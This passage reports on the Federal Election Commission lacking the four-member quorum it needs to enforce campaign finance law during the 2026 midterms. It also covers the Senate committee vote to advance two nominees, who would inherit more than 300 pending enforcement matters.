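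The FEC couldn't enforce even its existing rules during the midterms. It had only two members, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), and it needs four to open an investigation or impose a penalty. On December 1, a Senate committee voted along party lines to send two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the full Senate (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). If confirmed, they would inherit more than 300 pending enforcement matters, according to *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement the reform group Issue One prepared ahead of the vote.
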